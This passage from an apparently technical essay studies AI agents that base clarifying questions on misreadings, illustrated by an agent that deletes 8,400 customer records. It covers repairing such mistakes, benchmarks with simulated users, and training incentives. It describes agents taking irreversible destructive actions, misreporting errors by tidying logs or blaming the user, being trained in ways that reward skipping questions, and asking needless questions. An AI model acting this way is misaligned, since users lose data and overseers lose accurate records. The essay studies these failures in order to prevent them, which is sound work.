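All four accounts support the same precaution. Before an irreversible action, the agent should name the action and what it will affect, and ask outright whether to go ahead:

"I'm about to permanently delete 8,400 customer records going back to December 2021. Those customers won't get Friday's letter. Should I go ahead?"

A user who reads this and says "yes" has agreed to the deletion on any of the accounts. Some users will say "yes" without reading it, so the agent should still keep a backup.

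A "yes" covers only what the question named. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes agents that commit too early when a request covers several items and the user has confirmed only one. The user would have confirmed the others if asked. Permission to delete 8,400 records likewise doesn't extend to another 2,000 that the agent finds later.

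Software can run a similar check automatically. *StateWise* (2026) does so after an agent proposes an action with side effects but before the action runs. It looks for stored notes that affect the choice of action, then uses existing evidence, read-only lookups or a question to the developer to check whether they are still valid. For the customer records, the note to check is "User wants old records deleted". A database lookup can't confirm that, so the agent would have to ask.

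### Why a correction may not be enough

If the agent deletes the records anyway, the user will eventually notice and object. The agent will probably apologise and change its plan, but the old reading can still affect its work. Lin and colleagues describe a user who wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting, and the user explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes, but the memo still plays down the failure, as it might for a board. In their coding tests, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases but revised their work in only 86.4%.

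More recent models can stumble over a simple change of mind. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks such as working out the cost of four bags. In some conversations, the user suggested buying two bags instead and then decided to stick with four. These are the average scores across all the tasks:

| What happened in the conversation | Correct answers |
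|---|---|
| The user revealed the task over several messages | 55.4% |
| The user also clarified one requirement without changing it | 51.0% |
| The user also suggested a change, then rejected it | 47.4% |

About half of the drop came from the extra discussion, and the rest from mentioning an idea that the user then rejected. An agent whose user has just ruled out a deletion is in a similar position, except that the agent raised the idea.

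*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when users replaced or withdrew several requirements. Eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of tasks when the final request came in one message, but 18% to 26% when they had to work it out from the conversations with the most changes. Conversation length explains little of this drop. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a long conversation in which nothing changed, and 0.469 for an equally long one with changes.

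Some models lose less accuracy on code. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested conversations in which users revealed, revised or switched what they wanted six times. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on maths problems, but only from 86% to 80% on software problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84% on the software problems. Three other models scored zero on them, and several agents ran out of permitted tool calls.

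The model's own earlier replies seem to cause much of the trouble. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify errors on problems that a model could usually solve from a single message. GPT-4o attributed roughly 70% to 90% of the errors to the model's previous replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing those replies from the conversation partly restored performance on maths problems.

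Telling a model to start again can also help. When Lin and colleagues instructed models to discard their earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request, the success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the researchers no longer detected traces of the old reading. This was a small test on older models, and most attempts still failed.

None of these studies tested a *confirmed mistake*, meaning a wrong reading that the agent treats as settled because the user gave a direct answer. Such a reading may be harder to drop, because the user's "five" stays in the log and still looks like support for the deletion.

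### Repairing the mistake

An agent that discovers a confirmed mistake should stop work on the task and follow these steps:

1. Find the first turn where the wrong reading appears.
2. List the later questions, answers, plan entries, memory notes and actions that rest on it.
3. Undo what it safely can.
4. Tell the user what it assumed and did, without presenting their answer as an instruction.
5. Ask the reading question, unless the user has already answered it.
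6. Ask again about any detail whose meaning has changed.

#### Finding where it started

In the customer-records case, the mistake starts with the agent's note "User wants old records deleted", so going back only to the question about years would leave the mistake in place.

The agent may not be the best judge of where it went wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* presents a method called Loci, which starts from a list of things the user might have meant and gives each a probability. It then scores each of the agent's earlier interpretations:

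chance that an interpretation is wrong = sum of the probabilities of the possible requests it rules out

Suppose that, after the user objects, the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants records from the past five years merged and corrected, and a 40% chance that they want this for all records. "Clean up means delete" rules out both possibilities, so it scores 1. "Only touch the past five years" rules out the second, so it scores 0.4. "Finish by Friday" rules out neither, so it scores 0. Loci removes interpretations with high scores, checks those in the middle with the user and keeps the rest, so here it would remove the deletion interpretation, ask whether the five-year limit is right and keep the deadline.

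In a guessing game played by a small Llama model, Loci took an average of 8.1 more exchanges to recover from a wrong guess, compared with 41.8 for starting over and 20.2 for checking the most recent interpretations first. In a version where Loci always checked with the user, recovery took 41% fewer exchanges than when the Llama model chose which of its own interpretations to check.

However, Loci needs a list that includes what the user meant, and the experiments assumed that users always answered its checks correctly. An agent repairing a confirmed mistake can't assume that, so its check has to spell out the interpretation.

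#### Tracing what depends on it

Deleting the first wrong note isn't enough, because the agent has drawn other conclusions from it. This is what the list might look like:

| Item | Does it rest on the wrong reading? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Note: "User wants old records deleted" | This is where it began | Remove it |
| Discovery of a column with last order dates | No | Keep it |
| Plan to delete records back to a certain date | Yes | Discard it |
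| The user's answer, "five" | No, but the agent's interpretation of it does | Keep the answer and check what it covers |
| Memory note: "User approved deleting five years of records" | Yes | Replace it with the exact question and answer |
| Deletion of the records | Yes | Restore them from a backup |
| Mailing list exported after the deletion | Yes | Export it again once the records are back |

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of tracing in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. Their method follows recorded links from a faulty memory to the claims, plans and actions that used it. It doesn't discard something just because it came later, and it keeps anything with independent support. It then redoes only the affected steps needed for a correct answer.

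On 150 test cases involving shopping, travel and customer support, the method produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, which relied on a language model's judgement. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. The method also needs someone to identify the faulty memory first, and a record of what each step relied on.

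Its test for independent support is also lenient. A plan that fixes both a destination and a budget passes if one sound source supports the destination alone. By the same rule, the plan to delete old records might pass because the date column exists. For an irreversible action, the agent should require support for the action itself.

#### Undoing it and keeping an accurate log

Restoring the records may be simple if the agent kept a backup, but it should first check whether anyone has changed the database since, so it doesn't overwrite newer work. The agent can't recall letters that have already gone out, so if Friday's mailing left out the deleted customers, it can only list who missed it and offer to prepare a second batch.

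*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that returns an agent to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The instructions tell the agent to use it when recent actions "rest on an assumption you now believe is wrong". The lesson matters because an agent that returned to the original request without it could easily read "clean up" as "delete" again.

The agent shouldn't tidy the log to make it look as though nothing went wrong. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over 319 tasks in which another agent had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. The error stayed in the plan throughout, while the researchers varied the log:

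| What the new agent saw | Next few entries it got right |
|---|---|
| The original log | 50% |
| A log edited to show the right value going in | 44% |
| The original log plus an uninformative note | 51% |
| The original log plus a note that explained the error | 66% |

The agents did worse with the edited log, even though it contained the right value. Pakhomov and colleagues can't say exactly why, because the explanatory note also showed that something still needed fixing. In a second experiment, a message saying that a database change had succeeded helped agents when it was true and hurt them when it was false. The customer-records agent should therefore log the deletion, the reason for it and the restoration, and claim success only after checking that the records are back.

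#### Telling the user and asking again

"As you instructed, I deleted five years of records" would be unfair to the user, who gave no such instruction. It would also hide the cause of the mistake from anyone who reads the log later. A better message describes both the assumption and the question's part in it:

"I took 'clean up' to mean delete, and I didn't say so when I asked how far back to go. When you answered 'five', I deleted 8,400 customer records. I've restored them all from this morning's backup. What would you like me to do with the old records?"

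If the user replies that they want duplicates merged and addresses corrected, the agent should write out the whole updated request and work from that. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with one model, Qwen3.5-122B, restating the user's final request in full removed the loss in partial credit that changes of mind had caused. They also noticed that agents making tool calls often put a new value in the wrong place. An agent could make the same mistake with the user's "five".

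"Five years" determined which records the deletion would remove. The user was thinking about corrections when they chose it, so it may still be right for the addresses, but it might not suit the duplicates. If a customer has one record from 2018 and another from 2024, an agent that looks only at the past five years will miss the older copy, and the customer will get two letters. The agent should ask, "Should I correct addresses only in records from the past five years? And should I merge duplicates even when one copy is older than that?"

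## Testing agents for this fault and training them out of it

Testing an agent on a copy of the database is safer than finding out from the loss of 8,400 records that it bases its questions on misreadings. The developer can give the agent ambiguous requests, with a user who knows which reading is right, and look at what its questions assume.

### Designing the test

Each test request needs two plausible readings that would leave the database in different states. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes a good way to check this, used to build the benchmark Drift-Bench++. Two models from different families each describe how the request differs from what the user really wants, and the researchers discard the request if the models disagree. Software then confirms that any detail meant to be missing is missing, and carries out both the user's true goal and the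 request as worded. An ambiguous request passes only if its readings give different results and one of them matches the true goal. These checks rejected 31% of candidate requests for an online shop and nearly half in two customer-service settings.

Once the requests are ready, each test runs like this:

1. Choose at random which reading the user wants, and tell only the user.
2. Let the agent look around, then ask or act as it sees fit.
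3. If it asks a question, save its current plan before the user replies.
4. Compare the question and the plan with the right reading.
5. Record whether the user corrects any false premise, and what the agent does next.

The random choice stops an agent from doing well by always guessing the more common reading. It also means the results don't show how often the agent would misread real requests, since most real users may want the same thing.

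Saving the agent's plan exposes the premise behind its question. If the plan contains a delete command and the user wants addresses corrected, "Should I go back two years or five?" counts as faulty. Some agents don't write their plans down, so the tester may have to copy the whole run when the agent asks its question, answer "five" and see what the agent does to the copied database. Several copies are better than one, because the same agent can behave differently each time.

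A model can label most of the questions using the presupposition check described earlier, but a person should review a sample that includes questions the model passed. The test should also include some clear requests, such as "Delete every customer record older than five years", to catch agents that ask unnecessary questions.

### Three rates

Suppose an agent attempts 200 ambiguous tasks and asks one question in 120 of them. Of those questions, 45 have a false premise, and the user answers 27 of the 45 without correcting it. These invented figures give three rates:

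| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions | 45 of 120 questions | 37.5% |
| Faulty questions confirmed | 27 of 45 faulty questions | 60% |
| Tasks affected | 27 of 200 tasks | 13.5% |

The rates are linked, because the share of tasks affected is the share in which the agent asks, times the share of questions that are faulty, times the share of faulty questions that users confirm:

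0.60 × 0.375 × 0.60 = 0.135

A developer can reduce the last figure by improving the agent's questions or by making them easier to object to. But an agent can also reduce it to zero by never asking anything. Since the test picks the right reading at random, that agent would misread about 100 of the 200 requests and still score perfectly on all three rates. So the tester should also report how many tasks the agent finished on the wrong reading, whether or not it asked.

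The 60% figure should also be split by type of premise. Suppose 25 of the faulty questions had a premise in the wording, and users corrected 18 of them. The other 20 had a premise behind the question, and users corrected none. The confirmation rate is then 28% for the first group and 100% for the second. Better wording might help with the first group, but the agent should have asked something else in the other 20 cases.

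With only 45 faulty questions, the 95% confidence interval for the confirmation rate is about 46% to 74%, so a developer would need many more tasks to compare two agents.

### How people reply to a wrong plan

The confirmation rate depends on the user as well as the agent. Testing with people is slow and expensive, so most researchers use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent comparison of simulated users with real people. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and some out-of-date records, and has to learn the rest from an "operator" who knows the current facts.

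In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records show that vehicle 1 has to be back by 11:40, but the operator knows it has to be back by 10:00 today. The operator also knows when vehicle 2 has to return, which sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan. Most of the facts that matter are paired with a similar one that doesn't, so the researchers can tell whether an agent is asking about the facts that matter or just asking a lot of questions.

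To decide which facts matter, they use software that finds the best possible plan. It scores a plan's loss from 0 for the best plan to 1 for one that can't be carried out. The value of a fact is then the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true:

value of a fact = minimum over all plans of the larger of (loss if the fact is true, loss if it is false)

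The value of learning a fact depends on what else the agent knows. Learning Vehicle 1's new return time is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other hidden facts. If mishandling the database counts as total failure, learning what "clean up" means would be worth the full 1, because no plan can both delete the records and keep them. Calculating these values is a practical way to identify the question an agent most needed to ask.

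Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks. They wrote 321 replies to a planning agent that ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers also simulated the operator with a model, giving it the same facts and a single prompt telling it how to answer. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated operator's.

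The people in that 43% said or hinted that the plan was wrong but didn't say why. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often people stay silent, and the 84% confidence calculated from it earlier is only an illustration. Still, an objection without a reason can leave a misreading in place. If a user replies "No, that's not right" to a plan to delete five years of records, the agent may well change the plan to delete two years instead.

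Participants also had help that ordinary users lack. They weren't experts in nursing or transport, so the app listed the hidden facts, could check each plan automatically, and gave hints about which fact a question concerned. Without this check, they would probably have accepted more wrong plans.

People also wrote less, averaging 24.2 characters per reply compared with the simulated operator's 35.1, not counting spaces and punctuation. But the agent's first plan was unworkable less often with people (32.9% of sessions) than with the simulated operator (48.5% of runs). After up to two revisions, the final plan was unworkable slightly more often with people (7.6%) than with the simulated operator (6.1%).

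### Building a more realistic user

The researchers used the human replies to build a better simulated operator, called CalOp. It produces each reply in three steps:

1. Ordinary code decides how to behave, for example whether to accept a plan, reject it, hint at the problem or correct it, and how long the reply should be. It draws these choices at random, at rates taken from the human sessions.
2. A model picks which facts the agent's message literally asks about.
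3. A second call to the model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

CalOp left out the correcting fact after 48% of wrong plans, close to the human figure. Across 11 measures of how people reply, it was about half as far from human behavior as the original simulated operator was. These results may overstate the fit, because the researchers tried several versions and scored CalOp on all 321 replies, including those it was built from. About 1% of its answers were wrong or invented. In one failure, CalOp mentioned a football match without adding that the person couldn't attend, an omission a real colleague might also make.

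Swapping the simulated operator changed the planning scores only slightly. On 24 of the smaller tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was unworkable 14 times with the original operator and 16 times with CalOp. Its final plan was the best possible 17 times with the original and 20 times with CalOp, although one more final plan was unworkable with CalOp. Each operator was tested in a single run, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

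In a test for false premises, though, the choice of user matters much more, because whether the user objects is part of the result. The table keeps the 45 faulty questions from the invented test and changes only the user:

| Simulated user | Premises in the wording corrected | Premises behind the question corrected | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the invented test | 72% | 0% | 13.5% |
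| Objects as often as RoomLine's callers when it mentioned a value in passing | 30% | 0% | 18.8% |
| Objects as often as RoomLine's callers when it asked outright | 90% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Volunteers whatever the agent needs | 93% | 93% | 1.6% |

The fault almost disappears with the last simulated user, although the agent hasn't improved, mainly because this user corrects premises that a real user couldn't see. If the agent asks, "Should I go back two years or five?", the simulated user might reply, "Five, but I only want the addresses corrected."

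CalOp's design suggests a better approach, in which ordinary code decides whether the simulated user objects and the model only writes the reply. The simulated user should answer what the question asks and object only to something in its wording. Since the real objection rate is unknown, a tester should try several rates and report the range of results.

### How well four models asked

Tang and colleagues then tested four current models on all 43 tasks, with CalOp as the operator. The last two columns show how many of the hidden facts the agent had learned before it submitted its first plan.

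| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Final plan unworkable | Facts that mattered | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable. So they can mostly do the planning, but they don't find out what they need to know. They also learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than they learned the look-alikes. On 17 of the larger tasks, though, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the look-alikes.

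GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions but still ended up with workable plans for 42% of the tasks, because it learned from the operator's rejections that something was wrong. The researchers therefore judge an agent's questions by its first plan. A test for false premises should also score the agent before the user sees any results, since the user may eventually notice the missing customers even if the agent's question was bad.

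Ask2Decide tests whether agents discover missing facts, not whether they have misread the request. Its operator answers only questions about specific things, so an agent can't ask "Any other constraints?" and get everything at once. This rule is sensible for the benchmark, but it would penalise an agent for asking "Have I misunderstood what you want?"

### What other benchmarks score

Drift-Bench, the predecessor of Drift-Bench++, does include false premises, but in the user's request. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models could already solve and altered the instructions in one of four ways: obscuring the goal, introducing a false assumption, changing or removing a detail, or making the wording ambiguous. False assumptions cut the success of seven models by an average of 41% on operating-system and database tasks, and by 34% on tasks that used online services.

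Letting agents ask questions improved their recovery from false assumptions by 1 to 17 percentage points on the system and database tasks, but made them do worse on the online services. Some agents started producing badly formatted commands once they could also talk to the user. Others took a technical error as a sign that the request was unclear, and gave up.

The benchmark also measures safety by checking whether an agent sought effective clarification before first using a high-risk tool. When the request contained false assumptions, agents acted safely in only about 29% of cases. But asking for a missing detail counts as clarification, so an agent that asked "Two years or five?" and then deleted the wrong records could pass as safe.

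The simulated user in Drift-Bench knows both the altered instruction and the original goal, so it can "guide agents toward the true goal". It also takes on one of five personalities. Agents succeeded 57% of the time with the avoidant user, who holds back details, and about 67% with the rational one. This variety is useful, but a user who is trying to guide the agent to the true goal will tend to make up for the agent's bad questions.

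Drift-Bench++ makes the user less accommodating by limiting their patience. A typical user starts with 10 points. Each question uses up 2 and each rejected answer uses up 4, so an agent can ask five questions, or ask one and have two answers rejected, before it has to submit its best attempt. In the customer-records case, every question about dates or backups would leave less patience for asking what "clean up" means.

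The questions can also change what the user wants. When an agent's question touches on a topic where the user might reconsider, the chance that they do ranges from 10% for the avoidant user to 80% for the dependent one. The user first answers according to their old wishes, then changes their mind without telling the agent. Someone asked "Two years or five?" might say "five", then realise that older customers should get the letter too, leaving the agent with an honest answer that is out of date. The designers chose these percentages rather than measuring them in real people, but the effect is plausible for anyone who hadn't thought about dates until the agent asked.

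With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent's model, asking still helped overall. These are the success rates for an agent that never asked, and for the best of the ten methods that did:

| Setting | Never asks | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Retail customer service | 49.9% | 71.6% |
| Airline customer service | 46.6% | 59.5% |

Zhang and colleagues also score the agent's questions with a measure called Aim, the share that touch on something the user wants but hasn't yet told the agent. When they simply told the agent to ask whenever it needed to, 36% of its questions in the shop and 59% in retail customer service were well aimed. But a question can be well aimed and still have a false premise. If the user hasn't said how far back to go, "How many years of records should I delete?" would count as well aimed even if the user doesn't want any records deleted.

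None of these benchmarks scores whether the premise of an agent's question is true. Drift-Bench++ compares its benchmark with more than forty others, but only on features such as limited patience and changing goals, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of those others scores premises. Until someone finds or builds a benchmark that does, a developer who wants the three rates will have to adapt an existing one. Drift-Bench++ would be a good starting point, because it already verifies its requests and limits what the user reveals. It mainly lacks a record of the agent's plan and a check of each question against that plan.

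### How training can reward the wrong question

Many methods for training agents to ask questions reward conversations that end well, so the simulated user affects what the agent learns as well as how it scores.

In the earlier example, where a wrong action counts as a loss of 10 and there is a 30% chance of a misreading, an agent that asks only one question has an expected loss of 1 + 3(1 − c). For "Two years or five?", c is now the share of misread requests in which the simulated user volunteers the right reading. Asking what the user wants and then asking for the date has an expected loss of about 2, so the two approaches break even when c is two thirds. If the simulated user volunteers the right reading more often than that, training will favour the question about years, and the agent will learn to rely on the user to correct it. Real users have no reason to do so, so c is close to 0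 and the same habit has an expected loss of 4.

The format of the questions can also limit what an agent learns. IntentRL's prompt requires questions to have two or three answer choices, so an agent trained with it gets no practice at asking open questions such as "What would you like done with the old records?" It could still learn to ask "Delete them, or merge and correct them?", but only if it thinks of both options.

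### Self-play

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant by having it talk to a simulated user. The user has an ambiguous question, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, and knows whether it means the men's team or the women's. The assistant can guess, give several answers or ask which one the user means. Its reward is:

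accuracy − α × questions asked − β × words in the answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The researchers told the assistant the values of α and β each time, so that it would learn to ask less when the penalty for questions was high and write less when the penalty for words was high. This worked fairly well for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Telling a model the penalties without training it was less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked in 24% of conversations when questions carried no penalty, but in 50% when each one lost it 20 points.

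Two features of this method would help with mistaken questions. The simulated user has instructions not to reveal the right interpretation when it answers a question, so it is less likely to correct the assistant's mistaken reading. The researchers also avoid rewarding lucky guesses by training the assistant only on conversations that use whichever type of move does best on average across all the interpretations of a request.

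But the method treats "ask a question" as a single type of move, so a question about years and a question about what "clean up" means would both count as asking. For each interpretation, the method then keeps the conversation with the highest reward. If the user wanted a deletion, that could well be the conversation in which the assistant immediately asked "Two years or five?" To prevent this, a developer would have to average the reward for each individual question over both readings, so that the question about years gains credit when the user wants a deletion and loses it when they want corrections.

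### Comparing asking with carrying on

*CLEAT* has a more direct way to find out whether a question is worth asking. From the same point in a conversation, it runs the agent several times, making it ask a particular question in some runs and letting it continue as it likes in others. The question's value is the difference between the average results:

value of a question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

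A small additional model learns to predict this value. During training, its predictions help choose which questions to try. After training, it makes the agent ask a question only if the predicted value is above zero, though the agent can still ask others on its own. A question that was useful early on may become unnecessary as the agent improves, so CLEAT keeps measuring the values throughout training. When the researchers stopped updating the predictions during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

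Applied to Qwen3 4B, CLEAT beat all the rival methods in all ten test settings. In travel planning, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best. In the airline setting, it scored 35.0%, while choosing questions by how much their answers would reveal scored 23.3%. That gap fits the earlier point about the value of information, that an answer helps only if it changes what the agent does.

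The results on false premises are more modest. One test contained requests with misleading assumptions, like the claim about adjective order that two rival methods left unchallenged. CLEAT's agent resolved every false premise in 51.5% of these tasks, up from 41.0% before training. An untrained model twice the size did equally well. CLEAT's agent gave the right answer in 61.3% of the tasks, so it sometimes answered correctly without resolving every false premise, which a developer who checked only the final answers would miss.

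These premises came from the user, and CLEAT's reward for this test included credit for resolving them. A developer could give similar credit for questions that expose the agent's own misreading, but the agent would first have to ask such a question. CLEAT picks what to ask about from a list of up to six items that a model writes in advance. For tasks with missing information, the prompt asks for "specific missing pieces of information", and a template turns the chosen item into a question that starts "Could you tell me". A model that has read "clean up" as "delete" would probably list the cut-off date and the backup period. CLEAT could work out which of these was more useful to ask about, but it couldn't pick anything that wasn't on the list. The agent could still ask a question of its own, but it would start from the same misreading.

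Adding one fixed option to every list, such as "what the user wants the result to look like", would therefore help. If the simulated user answered realistically, the comparison should show that this question was useful on ambiguous requests and a waste of time on clear ones. This is a guess, because nobody has tried it. The CLEAT paper also notes that its tests used only simulated users.

### The risk of asking too much

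An obvious worry is that training agents to ask will produce agents that never stop. Berant and colleagues' results show that this depends on where the agent starts. The table gives the share of conversations in which Gemma 2 9B asked a question, averaged over all the costs it was given:

| Type of question | Version | Ambiguous | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Before training | 66.8% | 64.8% |
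| General knowledge | After training | 40.3% | 26.5% |
| Financial documents | Before training | 18.0% | 4.8% |
| Financial documents | After training | 42.9% | 20.6% |

On general knowledge, the untrained model asked for clarification in about two thirds of conversations, whether or not the question was ambiguous, and training made it much more selective. On financial documents, it rarely asked before training, and training raised needless questions from about one in twenty clear cases to one in five. Its accuracy score on clear questions still rose from 69.5 to 79.5, so most users would probably accept the extra questions. Some of the remaining questions also carried no penalty under the rules, since the best choice in hindsight was to ask in 15.6% of the clear cases.

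CLEAT's agent mostly avoided this problem. On another set of requests, it asked a question in 85.6% of the cases where something was missing, and it correctly decided whether to ask in 84.0% of all cases, including those where the request was clear. Some rival methods asked nearly as often but were much worse at judging when a question was needed. Developers should therefore include clear requests in both training and testing, and report needless questions alongside the three rates.

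Punishing agents for false premises could cause the opposite problem. Suppose that the agent can either ask "Two years or five?", with an expected loss of 4, or delete the records and guess the date. If a wrong date counts as a loss of 4 and the two dates are equally likely, guessing adds an expected loss of 2 in the 70% of cases where the user wants a deletion:

3 + 0.70 × 2 = 4.4

The agent is slightly better off asking. Now suppose the developer adds a penalty of 5 for any question with a false premise. The agent's question has one 30% of the time, so its expected loss rises to 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 5.5, and the agent does better by deleting the records without asking. An open question about what the user wants would be better than either, with an expected loss of 2, but training can't reward that question unless the agent sometimes tries it. The developer should at least apply the same penalty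 when the agent acts on a wrong reading without asking. That raises the expected loss of guessing to 5.9, so the agent no longer gains by skipping the question.
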